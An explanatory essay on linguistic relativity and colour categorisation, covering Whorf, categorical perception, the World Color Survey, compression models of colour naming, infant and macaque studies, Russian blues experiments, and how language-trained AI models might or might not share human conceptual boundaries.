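# Linguistic relativity and whether AI trained on language inherits human conceptual divisions

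## What would it mean for an AI to inherit human conceptual divisions?

Linguistic relativity is the claim that the language a person speaks influences how they think or perceive. Languages differ in the distinctions their speakers have to make. Greek has one word for light blue and another for dark blue, and no word that covers both. Korean speakers must choose between a word for fitting tightly inside something and a word for fitting loosely, where English speakers say "in" for either. Linguists and psychologists have argued for most of a century over whether such differences affect only speech or also memory, perception and reasoning.

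The same question arises for AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote, and many image-recognition systems learn from photographs with captions. Human words are much of the material from which these systems form any categories they have. Whether the systems end up with human categories depends on what it means to have a category, and the debate about people is a good starting point for that question.

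### Whorf's principle

The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf gave the idea its best-known form. In *Science and Linguistics*, Whorf (1940) argued against "natural logic", his name for the view that people first form thoughts using reasoning common to everyone and then use language only to express them. He held instead that "we dissect nature along lines laid down by our native languages." On his account, experience is a flux that speakers sort according to their community's unspoken agreement. He reported that Hopi has a single noun for everything that flies except birds, so an insect, an aeroplane and a pilot share a word. From such cases he drew a "new principle of relativity": people who observe the same physical facts will form the same view of the world only if their languages are alike or there is some way to convert between them.

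According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*, Whorf treated this as a fact already discovered by comparing languages rather than a hypothesis to be tested. He also considered it close to a necessary truth: people must use language to think, languages differ in structure, so thinking differs too. But his evidence is all about language, not thought. The Hopi noun that covers both pilots and insects is evidence about Hopi vocabulary. It doesn't show whether Hopi speakers find the two more alike than English speakers do, and the essay reports no experiment on that question. Whorf even remarked that the shared word gives Hopi speakers no difficulty because the situation makes clear which thing they mean, which suggests that they do distinguish pilots from insects.

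The anthropologist Harry Hoijer coined the phrase "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis" in 1954, after the death of Whorf, who had been Edward Sapir's student. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a testable version needs two claims that researchers establish separately. The linguistic claim is that speakers of one language must mark some feature that speakers of another may leave out. The psychological claim is that speaking the first language has a specified relation to a specified effect on cognition.

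Linguistic determinism is the strong claim that language fixes or limits what a person can think. English speakers easily see that navy and sky blue differ, even though English calls both "blue", and this counts against determinism. The weaker claim that language has some influence on thought is trivially true, as Khalidi (2023) points out in *Language-Thought Processes*, because every successful conversation changes what somebody thinks. Borrowing from the philosopher Peter Carruthers, Khalidi defends a position between the two. He argues that a language makes some thoughts more likely or more accessible to its speakers, and that this effect appears even in tasks that do not call for the words in question.

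Linguistic determinism is worth reconsidering for models that learn from text alone. People can notice distinctions their vocabulary leaves out through sight and touch, which these models lack. However, text expresses far more distinctions than there are individual words for. English has only one basic word for blue, yet English writers often distinguish dark blue from light blue when they describe navy uniforms and pale skies.

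### Words and concepts

A word is a public label, while a concept is whatever lets a person or system group some cases together and treat them differently from others. Words and concepts often occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Lupyan and Zettersten, in *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, describe two views of how words and concepts are connected. On the "cognitive priority" view, people already have the concept, and learning the word attaches a label to it. On the "linguistic priority" view, which they defend, learning the word helps to form the concept. They use the word "tree" as an example. The US National Park Service defines a tree, roughly, as over 20 feet tall with a trunk more than two inches thick at a height of four and a half feet, and it is hard to believe that everyone who observes nature would draw the line there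 unprompted. Similarly, the English word "on" groups a plate on a table with a painting on a wall and a handle on a door. Someone without the word could notice what the three have in common, but every English speaker has to learn it. The case is even stronger for "meanwhile" and "opinion", which don't refer to anything with a visible shape.

They concede that their argument has limits. Nobody could learn "meanwhile" without some prior sense of time, so language organises material that perception and biology have partly organised already. How much each contributes probably varies by concept.

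If words only label categories that people form by other means, an AI model could learn the labels without the categories. But if learning words is part of how the categories form, a model trained on words goes through at least part of the same process. Lupyan and Zettersten mention in passing that people blind from birth also learn the basic colour words, so a person can have ordinary competence with "blue" without having seen the colour.

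### Categorical perception

The classic example of a boundary that appears to change perception itself comes from speech. When a speaker says "ba" or "pa", the voice onset time is the gap between the lips opening and the vocal folds starting to vibrate. English speakers produce /b/ with a gap near 0 milliseconds and /p/ with a gap near 60. As the gap lengthens, listeners switch from hearing /b/ to hearing /p/ at around 20 milliseconds.

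In the 1950s, Alvin Liberman, Katherine Harris and colleagues used synthetic speech, which can include every value between two consonants, to study how listeners tell consonants apart. They showed that listeners do this more easily when the sounds belong to different categories than when an equal acoustic difference lies within one category, an effect called categorical perception (Haskins Laboratories, *Legacy*). *Moving away from deficiency models* (Kutlu, Chiu and McMurray, 2022) gives an example based on the delay between the lips opening and the voice starting. Listeners easily distinguish delays of 10 and 30 milliseconds, because the first is a /b/ and the second a /p/, but find it hard to distinguish 40 from 60, because both are /p/.

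Experience with a particular language seems to affect where along a range of speech sounds listeners can most easily tell them apart. In *Discriminability Along the Voicing Continuum*, Abramson and Lisker played listeners three syllables, two of them identical, and asked which was different. English speakers did best near the one boundary between their language's categories. Thai has three categories along the same range, and Thai speakers did best near its two boundaries, at −20 and +40 milliseconds (a negative value means that the voice starts before the lips open). The Spanish results were unclear, which Abramson and Lisker blamed on poor communication with those participants.

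Later work has weakened the finding considerably. *The myth of categorical perception* (McMurray, 2022) reviews fifty years of experiments and concludes that the strongest forms of the claim are wrong and that listeners encode sound largely continuously. In *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code* (2020), Fox, Leonard and colleagues recorded directly from the cortex of seven people as they listened to six syllables ranging from "ba" to "pa". Some patches of cortex responded more to /b/ and others to /p/, as expected if the brain sorts the sounds into categories, but both kinds also responded more strongly to some voice onset times than to others within their preferred category.

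The listeners in that study still switched labels sharply between 20 and 30 milliseconds. As Kutlu and colleagues explain, a sharp switch in labelling can come from graded perception plus a habit of always giving the likelier answer. Similarly, if a chatbot answers "blue" up to some shade and "green" after it, we learn where its labels change but very little about how it represents the shades.

### How models learn from words

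A text-only model learns by predicting words. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers that starts out random. Given "On a clear day the sky is", the model passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every possible next token. If the next token in the training text was "blue", the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that "blue" would have scored higher. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings, but most of its vocabulary and general knowledge comes from the prediction stage.

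A model represents each item as a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers work like coordinates on a map, except that there are hundreds or thousands of them instead of two. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up close together, even though no one supplies a definition of a word like "blue". This happens because closeness lets the model reuse what it has learned about one word to predict the other.

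A language-supervised vision model learns from pictures as well as text. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two parts, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Suppose a training step uses four photographs and their four captions. Four of the sixteen possible pairings are correct. The training program adjusts both parts so that the embeddings in the correct pairs move closer together and those in the other twelve move apart. A user can later sort a new photograph by checking whether its embedding is nearer to that of "a photo of a blue car" or "a photo of a green car". If captions never reflect a difference between pictures, representing that difference does little to help the matching, so the habits of caption writers directly affect how the model represents images.

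### Comparing two similarity structures

A person and a model have no corresponding parts to match, so representational similarity analysis compares distances between items instead. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three steps: recording how each system represents every item, tabulating how far apart each pair of items is within each system, and correlating the tables.

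In this example, a person rates how different each pair of three shades (navy, sky blue and leaf green) looks on a scale from 0 to 10. A researcher computes the distances between the embeddings of the same shades in each of two models. The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and sky blue | 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Sky blue and leaf green | 6 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
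| Navy and leaf green | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Model A puts the pairs in the same order as the person, so the rank correlation is 1. Model B's correlation is −0.5, and its distances are consistent with a system that arranges shades by lightness and ignores hue. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since a random ordering would match the person's one time in six. Twenty items yield 190 pairs, and researchers shuffle the item labels thousands of times to see how high a correlation can arise by chance.

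The result also depends on the choice of measure. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine one system that uses 99% of its neurons for signal A and 1% for signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. The two systems hold the same information, but they score as very different under representational similarity analysis and as identical under a method that predicts one system's activity from the other's.

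### Four things "inheriting a division" could mean

Suppose someone claims that a model has inherited the human division between blue and green. The claim could mean any of the following.

- Same word boundaries: the model applies "blue" and "green" to the shades to which people apply them.
- Same similarity structure: shades that people find alike lie close together in the model, and shades that people find different lie far apart. Extra distance at the boundary between blue and green would be the model's counterpart of categorical perception.
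- Label effects: an active word changes how the model handles a shade at that moment, so that removing the word changes the result.
- Stable boundaries: the model still separates blue from green where people would when the case is unlike anything in training, or when someone optimises hard against the category, for instance by searching millions of images for the one that scores highest as "blue".

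A colour meter can reproduce the boundary between two colour words without sharing anything else about how people divide colours. It measures the wavelength of a light and prints "blue" below about 490 nanometres and "green" above. It represents the light only by wavelength, so 480 and 500, which fall on either side of the boundary, are no further apart than 460 and 480. A vision model trained on photographs without captions could be the reverse case, arranging shades much as people do but having no words for them.

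Real models show a similar split, but with numbers instead of colours. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between the internal representations of the numbers 4 to 20 in six small open language models. In all six, 9 and 10 were further apart than a smooth scale of magnitude predicts, while a control position at 15 showed no such extra distance. Yet when Cacioli asked the models whether a number had one digit or two, only two models switched answers at or near 10. Some of the failures look like trouble with the test format, since one model mostly chose by the position of the answer option. The models showed no extra distance between "cold" and "hot" temperatures, but this result is hard to interpret because the test places people's boundary near 22°C, and few people would call 23°C hot. The digit boundary is also a feature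 of how people write numbers, so the study is better evidence that a model's labels and internal distances can disagree than that models pick up human concepts.

The effects of labels depend on whether language is in use at the time. The psychologist Dan Slobin proposed that a language affects what its speakers attend to while they prepare to speak, and that the effect fades soon after they stop. Khalidi likewise separates processes that use language as they happen from those that do not, and doubts that the two have much in common. Two people might agree on the name of every shade and on how similar each pair is, while only one of them becomes slower at telling blue from green when prevented from naming the colors silently. A comparable experiment on a model would test how it judges color matches with and without first writing "this patch is blue." The contrast is less clean for a text-only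 model because words are its only input, so the more useful test is whether a particular label in the text changes the result.

Stable boundaries are the hardest to establish. A classifier might agree with people on every square of a paint chart and still give its highest "blue" score to a pattern of static that no one would call blue. Looking inside the model may not expose the problem beforehand. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) notes that methods based on internal representations mostly detect concepts researchers already know to look for, and lists this as a weakness. Success at learning new tasks doesn't show that boundaries are stable either. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths found a U-shaped relationship, in which models with very human-like or very unhuman representations learned well from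 a few examples, while those in the middle did worse. A system can therefore learn "blue" quickly from a handful of samples and still extend it differently than people would. People rely on stable boundaries when they give a system a goal in words and let it search hard for ways to meet that goal. One reason to expect AI to inherit such boundaries anyway is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world supports compact summaries on which a wide range of learners, including humans, converge.

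## Why do languages divide colours differently, and why not arbitrarily?

Colour is useful for finding categories that many learners might share, because wavelength varies continuously. A community could in principle put the border between what English speakers call blue and green anywhere, or have no border there. If unrelated languages still roughly agree on where colours begin and end, something other than the words must explain the agreement.

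When the anthropology student Paul Kay arrived in Tahiti in 1959, he expected to struggle with the local colour words because his teachers believed that cultures divide the spectrum arbitrarily. According to Nautilus' *Why Red Means Red in Almost Every Language*, he found them easy. Tahitian had a single word for green and blue, a category linguists call "grue", but most of its other colour words matched categories Kay already knew. Another anthropologist, Brent Berlin, had found the same categories, including grue, among speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico.

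### From twenty languages to 110

Berlin and Kay interviewed speakers of 20 languages and added the colour vocabularies of 78 more from earlier anthropological work. They studied basic colour terms, which are common, single-word names for colours that are not kinds of another colour ("green" but not "lime green"). Kay and Cook describe the method in *World Color Survey*. After establishing a speaker's basic terms, the researchers laid clear acetate over a board of 329 colour chips. For each term, the speaker used a grease pencil to mark every chip it could name, then picked the best example.

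Their book, *Basic Color Terms* (1969), concluded that all languages seemed to take their basic colour terms from the same eleven categories: white, black, red, green, yellow, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey. Languages also seemed to acquire these terms in a partly fixed order. With two terms, speakers separate light and warm colours from dark and cool ones. A third term picks out red, then a term for green or yellow is added, and blue and brown follow later. Kay and his colleagues have since revised the details of this sequence, but its outline has survived.

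Anthropologists objected immediately. Twenty languages was a small sample, the data for some languages came from a single speaker, and everyone interviewed lived around San Francisco and also spoke English. John Lucy later argued, more fundamentally, that the researchers were bound to find English colours everywhere because they themselves decided which English colour each foreign category "counted as".

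The World Color Survey was meant to settle the question. From the late 1970s, linguist-missionaries in the field collected colour names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages in 45 families, an average of 24 speakers per language. They showed each speaker 330 colour chips one at a time, in scrambled order, and asked for the name of each colour. Then they showed all the chips together on a board and asked for the best example of each term.

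With that much data, Kay and Terry Regier could test the match statistically. They calculated the centre of every named category and measured how tightly the centres clustered across languages. They then used a computer to rotate each language's naming pattern around the hue circle by a random angle, which kept the categories' sizes but removed any agreement about their positions. In 1,000 such trials, the rotated centres never clustered as tightly as the real ones.

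Speakers' choices of the best example of each colour cluster more tightly still. Regier, Kay and Cook (2005), in *Universal Foci and Varying Boundaries in Linguistic Color Categories*, pooled every speaker's choices. The lightest chip received 2,048 votes and the darkest 1,988, and the other peaks were a yellow (752), a red (668), a green (351) and a blue (253), all close to the chips English speakers choose. Some of this agreement may come from the board, though. Each chip had roughly the strongest saturation available at its hue and lightness, and some hues can be far more saturated than others, so people asked for the best red may point to the most vivid one.

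### Berinmo and Himba

The best-known counter-evidence comes from Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. One covers most of what English speakers call green and blue. Another covers yellow, some orange and part of green, so the boundary between the two terms runs through the middle of the English category "green".

In *Color categories are not universal*, Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000) tried to replicate Eleanor Rosch Heider's work from the early 1970s. Heider had studied the Dani, another New Guinea people, whose language has two basic colour terms, and reported that even they remembered the best examples of English colours more easily. Berinmo speakers showed no such advantage once the researchers corrected for response bias. (They did show effects at their own language's boundaries, which bears on perception more than on naming.) Roberson and colleagues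 concluded, contrary to the usual account, that people learn the boundaries from their language and that the best example is just the middle of the resulting category. The main universal constraint they accepted is that if two shades share a name, the shades between them do too.

For a second case, reported in *Color categories*, Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues asked 31 Himba adults, semi-nomadic cattle herders in northern Namibia, to name 160 colour chips. Himba also has five basic colour terms. One, *burou*, is a recent loan from Afrikaans by way of a neighbouring dialect and covers mostly greens, blues and purples. The dictionary translates *zoozu* as "black", yet only 35% of speakers chose a black chip as its best example, and others chose a light blue or a medium green. For some chips in the regions of English brown and purple, agreement on a name was as low as 20%. The Himba also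 have a separate vocabulary for the colours of animal hides, which supplied 8.6% of all the names they gave.

The *zoozu* result is hard to reconcile with the idea that colour categories grow outwards from six fixed points. But the similarity between Himba and Berinmo colour terms is also hard to explain if colour boundaries can fall anywhere. Himba speakers live in open desert and scrub, and Berinmo speakers live in dense rainforest on the far side of the Indian Ocean, yet their colour terms are similar in number and range.

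Regier and colleagues replied with a simple model of Berinmo. They placed a bell-shaped hill at the best example of each of the five terms and named every chip after whichever hill was highest at that point. This reproduced 90% of the Berinmo names, and 84% when they used the peaks from the worldwide survey instead of Berinmo speakers' own choices. They acknowledge that a good fit is not very surprising with five adjustable hill widths. More persuasively, they observe that Yaminahua in Peru, Colorado in Ecuador and Iwam in Papua New Guinea have colour maps that look much like the Berinmo one.

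### Cutting up an uneven space

So boundaries vary, but within limits. In 2007 Regier, Kay and Naveen Khetarpal proposed an explanation for both facts, starting from the shape of human colour space. Scientists measure colour differences in a space called CIELAB, where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The 330 chips form an uneven ball in this space, with strong reds and yellows bulging outwards and blues and greens forming depressions.

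Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, set out the method. A naming system is good if chips with the same name look alike and chips with different names don't. Its score is

W = Σ sim(x, y) over pairs with the same name + Σ [1 − sim(x, y)] over pairs with different names,

where sim(x, y) = exp(−0.001 d²) and d is the CIELAB distance between the two chips. Chips 10 units apart have a similarity of 0.90, so naming them alike adds 0.90 to the score and naming them differently adds only 0.10. For chips 50 units apart the similarity is 0.08 and the preference reverses.

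The bulges in human colour space make a partition score better in some positions than in others, so the theory can predict the locations of categories as well as their sizes. In a perfectly even space, rotating a partition would not change its score, and the theory would predict only the sizes.

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal searched for high-scoring partitions by assigning the chips to categories at random, then having a program move one chip at a time to whichever category raised W most, until no move raised it further. The results closely resembled real languages with three, four, five and six colour terms. Quite different partitions sometimes scored almost equally well. When Jraissati and Douven repeated the search for three categories, they usually got a yellow-green category where most three-term languages have red, at only a slightly lower score. Such near-ties leave room for languages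 to differ, though not every arrangement is equally good.

The same criterion does badly on English-sized vocabularies. With eleven categories, Jraissati and Douven's best solution had no red category. It split the range of French *rouge* between orange and dark purple, and added cyan and teal categories that French lacks. They suggest that other pressures begin to matter as vocabularies grow.

### Colour naming as compression

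The partition theory also leaves out the cost of having more words. A researcher has to choose the number of categories in advance. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, include that cost by treating a vocabulary as a compression scheme. A speaker squeezes a very large number of possible shades into a few words, and a listener tries to recover the shade. According to their theory, an efficient language minimises

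I(M;W) − β I(W;U).

- M is the meaning the speaker wants to get across. It is a small cloud of probability around a colour, since nobody perceives a shade with perfect precision.
- U is the particular colour the speaker has in mind, drawn from that cloud.
- W is the word the speaker chooses.
- I(M;W) is the complexity of the vocabulary: how many bits of information the word carries about the speaker's meaning. One word for everything costs 0 bits.
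- I(W;U) is its informativeness: how many bits the listener gains about the colour by hearing the word.
- β sets how much a bit of informativeness is worth in bits of complexity.

A word can't give the listener more information about the colour than it carries about the speaker's meaning. At β of 1 or below, the accuracy gained from extra words therefore never outweighs the added complexity, and no system does better than one word for everything. As β grows without limit, every chip gets its own word. Real languages fall between these extremes.

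In a simple example, a language has only two words for four colour chips in a row. Suppose a speaker who sees a chip has that exact shade in mind 90% of the time and each neighbouring shade 5% of the time. The two end chips have only one neighbour, so their figures are 95% and 5%. All four chips come up equally often.

The two words can group neighbouring chips (1 with 2 and 3 with 4) or alternate chips (1 with 3 and 2 with 4). Each word covers half the cases either way, so both systems require exactly 1 bit. Before hearing a word, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about the colour. With neighbours grouped, the word for chips 1 and 2 leads the listener to expect shade 1 with 50% probability, shade 2 with 47.5% and shade 3 with 2.5%, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.86 bits. With alternate chips grouped, the blur around each chip extends to neighbouring shades that all belong to the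 other word, so the uncertainty falls by only 0.62 bits.

Now suppose that chip 1 is the colour of a staple fruit and comes up 70% of the time, while the others come up 10% each. The table gives the results with β set to 3, and lower scores are better.

| How often chips come up | Grouping | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1, 2 / 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.86 | −1.57 |
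| Equally | 1, 3 / 2, 4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.87 |
| Equally | 1 / 2, 3, 4 | 0.81 | 0.67 | −1.19 |
| Chip 1 70% of the time | 1, 2 / 3, 4 | 0.72 | 0.66 | −1.27 |
| Chip 1 70% of the time | 1 / 2, 3, 4 | 0.88 | 0.73 | −1.31 |

The best cut has moved from the middle of the row to the gap between chips 1 and 2, although the colours look the same as before. Two communities with identical eyes could therefore both have efficient vocabularies and still put a boundary in different places. The new cut is only slightly better than the middle one here, and at a β of 2 the middle cut would still be best.

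Zaslavsky and colleagues applied the full version to the 110 survey languages and American English, choosing a β for each language. They estimated how often people need each colour from some of the languages and tested the account on the rest. In those held-back languages, the average shortfall from the theoretical optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for a rival account that measures complexity by counting colour terms. The real naming systems also looked more like this account's optimal systems than the rival's. The journal version, *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), reports that small changes in β alone account for much of the variation between languages. As β rises, the optimal system gains categories at particular thresholds, in an order that roughly follows Berlin and Kay's sequence.

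The idea also seems to work outside colour. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applies it to names for containers and animals. It finds that a series of efficient animal vocabularies reproduces parts of a proposed order in which languages add animal terms.

Near-optimal efficiency is weaker evidence for the theory than it sounds, however. Artificial naming systems built from randomly placed bell-shaped categories often come closer to the theoretical limit than real languages do, and some look nothing like any known language. Efficiency rules out implausible systems such as the alternating one above, but many systems unlike human ones are also efficient. The close resemblance between real and optimal systems is better evidence than the efficiency scores.

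In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used neural networks to simulate how a language could become efficient without anyone designing it. Each generation of networks learned colour words from the previous one and used them to communicate. This combination led to efficient systems similar to human ones, and did so more clearly than learning or communication alone.

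### What people need to talk about

The fruit example assumed that some colours come up in conversation more than others. Edward Gibson and colleagues argued in 2017 that this difference drives colour naming in all languages. They found that languages let speakers communicate warm colours (reds and yellows) more precisely than cool ones, and that objects in photographs tend to be warmer in colour than their backgrounds. People talk about objects more than backgrounds, so colour vocabularies may have become more precise for warm colours.

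*Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) showed that this evidence is ambiguous. The researchers built artificial vocabularies by grouping 80 colour chips purely by appearance, and these vocabularies also favoured warm colours. But perception could not explain everything. When the researchers worked out which pattern of needs would let each vocabulary convey the most information, the pattern for real languages differed from the one for the artificial vocabularies. Gibson's photograph-based estimate of need also fitted the real languages better (a correlation of 0.83) than the estimate based on appearance alone (0.32).

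Researchers can also estimate how much people need to refer to each colour by working backwards from the best examples of colour words that speakers of 130 languages chose, assuming those choices are efficient. By this estimate, people need to refer to some bright yellows and reds up to 36 times as much as some browns and pastel blue-greens. Need is high for the colours of ripe fruit that primates eat and low for those of unripe fruit. Adding these needs to the compression model improves its predicted colour maps for 84% of the survey languages. This is a reasonable test, because the needs come from the best-example task and the maps from the separate naming task. But nobody in this work counted how often people mention each colour. Until someone does so in many languages, the estimates of need will rest partly on the assumption that vocabularies are efficient.

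### Do the categories come before the words?

All these accounts take the human sense of colour similarity as given. They do not settle whether people sort colours into groups before they learn any colour names, and the evidence from infants and monkeys conflicts.

Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, tested infants with colours from the World Color Survey's chart. Live Science's *Babies Can Sort Colors Before They Learn the Words for Them* reports that the study used 14 hues of equal lightness and tested 179 babies aged four to six months, relying on the fact that babies look longer at things that seem new. Each baby first got used to one hue and then saw it next to another. If the baby looked longer at the second hue, the researchers inferred that the baby treated it as new. The babies' responses fell into five groups, matching distinctions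 that are common across languages: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Several of the boundaries also lined up with the axes along which the early visual system compares signals from the cones, the eye's colour receptors.

Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do* says the result suggests that babies are most likely born with these categories. That goes further than the evidence, because four-month-olds have spent months around people and the toys and clothes those people choose, and all of the babies came from a single culture.

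Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) raised the same objection in *The origin of color categories* and tested macaque monkeys instead. Macaques have almost the same colour vision as humans but no language. Four animals saw a colour, waited briefly, and earned a reward for picking the exact match from four options. The researchers looked for patterns in the mistakes over 209,456 trials. An animal with a category for blue should err towards the centre of that category, mistaking a greenish blue for a pure blue more often than the reverse. If two shades just look more alike than the colour chart implies, the animal should confuse them equally often in both directions.

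All four monkeys made biased choices around a peach and a teal, but their mistakes were symmetrical, so a flaw in the colour chart explained the biases better than shared categories did. When the researchers applied the same analysis to data from English-speaking humans, they found category biases in addition to the effects of the chart. They conclude that shared colour categories need something beyond vision, and that language is a plausible candidate.

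One monkey did have a colour category of its own, centred on pea green. Garside and colleagues cite it as proof that monkeys can form colour categories and that the method can detect them. But that monkey also had a small lesion in its visual cortex and saw the options in a slightly different layout from the others, which weakens the evidence.

Experience without words may be enough to create colour categories. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) spent nine years training two macaques with twelve objects in six hues. Each monkey then showed four to six biases in a matching task, while untrained animals showed two. The two trained monkeys' biases fell in somewhat different places, and the modelling could not distinguish true categories from distortions in the colour chart.

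Other species have also seemed to show colour categories. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes experiments in which pigeons learned to match colours to one of three samples. When the experimenters changed the training colours, the birds still switched from one match to another at about the same hues. But as with "ba" and "pa", a sharp switch does not rule out graded perception.

The infant and monkey findings may conflict less than they seem to. The babies' boundaries line up with the cone axes, and Garside and colleagues found that both human and monkey choices lean away from the ends of one of those axes. Both results fit a visual system that supplies weak boundaries, which people then turn into shared categories by talking and by caring about the same things. Some of the babies' groups could also reflect uneven spacing between the test hues. Standard colour distances did not predict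 which hues the babies treated as new, but that doesn't rule out uneven spacing, because the monkey study's main lesson is that those distances are unreliable.

### What the eye settles and what speakers settle

Speakers have the most freedom over how many colour terms to use. Kay and Cook describe an experiment in which a chain of people learned a colour vocabulary, each from the output of earlier learners. The experimenters fixed only the number of terms, and the resulting systems were statistically close to those of survey languages with the same number. Once a community has four or five basic terms, human vision appears to determine much of how those terms divide the colours.

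Languages differ in where they divide colours. Karajá, a Brazilian language with four basic colour terms, puts yellow, green and blue in one category. Korean separates yellow-green from green, and Russian and Greek each have two basic terms for blue. Local needs may explain some of these cases, and the compression model accounts for Karajá well once it allows for them. Speakers of the same language also differ in their best examples of red, yellow, green and blue, and Kay and Cook report that these differences are far larger than the average differences between languages.

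This is encouraging but limited evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. People with little or no contact with one another have arrived at similar colour categories, and there are good explanations of why. But much of the agreement comes from the human eye rather than from light. Human colour space bulges at the reds and yellows because of how the cones' sensitivities overlap, and a machine that learned about colour from a spectrometer would find no such bulge. To arrive at human colour categories, it would have to learn the shape of human colour space from another source, such as how people write and talk about colours.

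## Do colour words change what people see?

Linguistic relativity predicts that people find two shades easier to tell apart when their language names them differently, an effect called categorical perception. Early studies suggested that they do. Later researchers have failed to reproduce some of the best-known results, and whether the effect appears depends heavily on the task.

### Grouping and remembering colours

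In 1984 Paul Kay and Willett Kempton compared English speakers with speakers of Tarahumara, a Mexican language whose speakers treat green and blue as shades of one colour, according to the Chicago Maroon. They used triads, in which a person judges which of three similar colours are most alike. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues, 2025) recounts that participants did two tasks with the same colours, one that favoured comparing them by appearance and one that favoured comparing them by category, and that a category effect appeared only in the second. Kay and Kempton concluded that there are "incursions of linguistic categorization into apparently nonlinguistic processes of thinking" (quoted in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, Cibelli, Xu and colleagues, 2016).

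In memory experiments, people's performance depended on where their own language divides colours. Debi Roberson and her colleagues briefly showed people a colour, then showed it again beside a different one and asked which they had seen. According to a summary by Cibelli and colleagues, English speakers did better when the two colours fell on opposite sides of the boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo did better at their own language's boundary, which runs through English "green", and had no such advantage at the English one. Both groups saw the same colours, so uneven spacing between the colours can't explain why the advantage appeared at different boundaries.

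Steven Pinker argued in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that such experiments reveal little about perception. A person who remembers both a shade and its name has two ways of recognising it later. Someone asked which two of three similar colour chips go together may fall back on the names because the question has no right answer.

### The Russian blues

*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment designed to meet both objections. Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboj* (light blue) and *sinij* (dark blue). On each trial, participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares matched it exactly. The question had a right answer, and all three squares stayed in view until the participant responded.

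The analysis covered 21 Russian speakers and 21 English speakers in the Boston area. The researchers used 20 blues, from light to dark. The wrong answer was either two steps from the right one (a "near" comparison) or four steps away ("far"). At the end, the Russian speakers sorted the blues into *goluboj* and *sinij*, and the English speakers sorted them into light and dark blue, so that the researchers could find each person's boundary.

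Participants also did some trials while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, which keeps the language system busy. As a control, they did others while remembering which four squares of a grid were black. The table gives average response times in milliseconds for near comparisons.

| Side task | Russian speakers, across boundary | Russian speakers, within category | English speakers, across boundary | English speakers, within category |
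|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Remember a grid | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Rehearse digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

With no side task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster at telling two blues apart when the blues had different Russian names than when they shared one. Remembering a grid pattern at the same time barely reduced this advantage, but rehearsing digits removed it. English speakers put the boundary between light and dark blue in nearly the same place, but they were no faster at telling apart blues on opposite sides of it. Neither group showed an advantage when the two blues were further apart in shade.

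The effect of the digits is easier to explain if Russian speakers silently name the squares than if years of speaking Russian have permanently sharpened their vision around the *sinij*/*goluboj* boundary. Rehearsing a number for a minute could stop the naming, but it shouldn't undo a permanent change in vision. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* points out that such naming may happen spontaneously whenever a Russian speaker looks at something blue, rather than as a deliberate strategy.

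With no side task, Russian speakers were less accurate on near comparisons across the boundary (87%) than within a category (93%). People tend to make more mistakes when they hurry, so haste could explain part of the 124-millisecond speed advantage across the boundary. The trials with the grid are better evidence, because the speed advantage was nearly as large and accuracy differed by only about two percentage points.

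In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (2020), Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes repeated the task without the side tasks. They suspected that averaging over many shades had created the advantage. Winawer and colleagues had only four trials for each pair of colours, too few to examine pairs separately, and their within-category average included the darkest pairs. If dark blues are harder to tell apart, those pairs would slow the within-category average whatever language people spoke, and would slow it more in people who respond slowly, as the Russian speakers did.

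Their first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 English-speaking controls at the University of Aberdeen, using 15 of the original 20 blues and 40 trials per pair. Participants did respond more slowly to darker pairs. Neither group was reliably faster at its boundary, and the groups did not differ in this. In a second experiment, 20 Russian speakers in Moscow also showed no advantage at the *sinij*/*goluboj* boundary.

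The Moscow participants also compared colours around the boundary between *goluboj* and *zelënyj* (green). In their summary, the researchers report a speed advantage there, but the evidence is weak. The overall distributions of response times differed, but including the boundary in the main statistical model did not improve its fit (p = 0.81). The researchers attribute the difference in average speed to slow responses on the bluer pairs.

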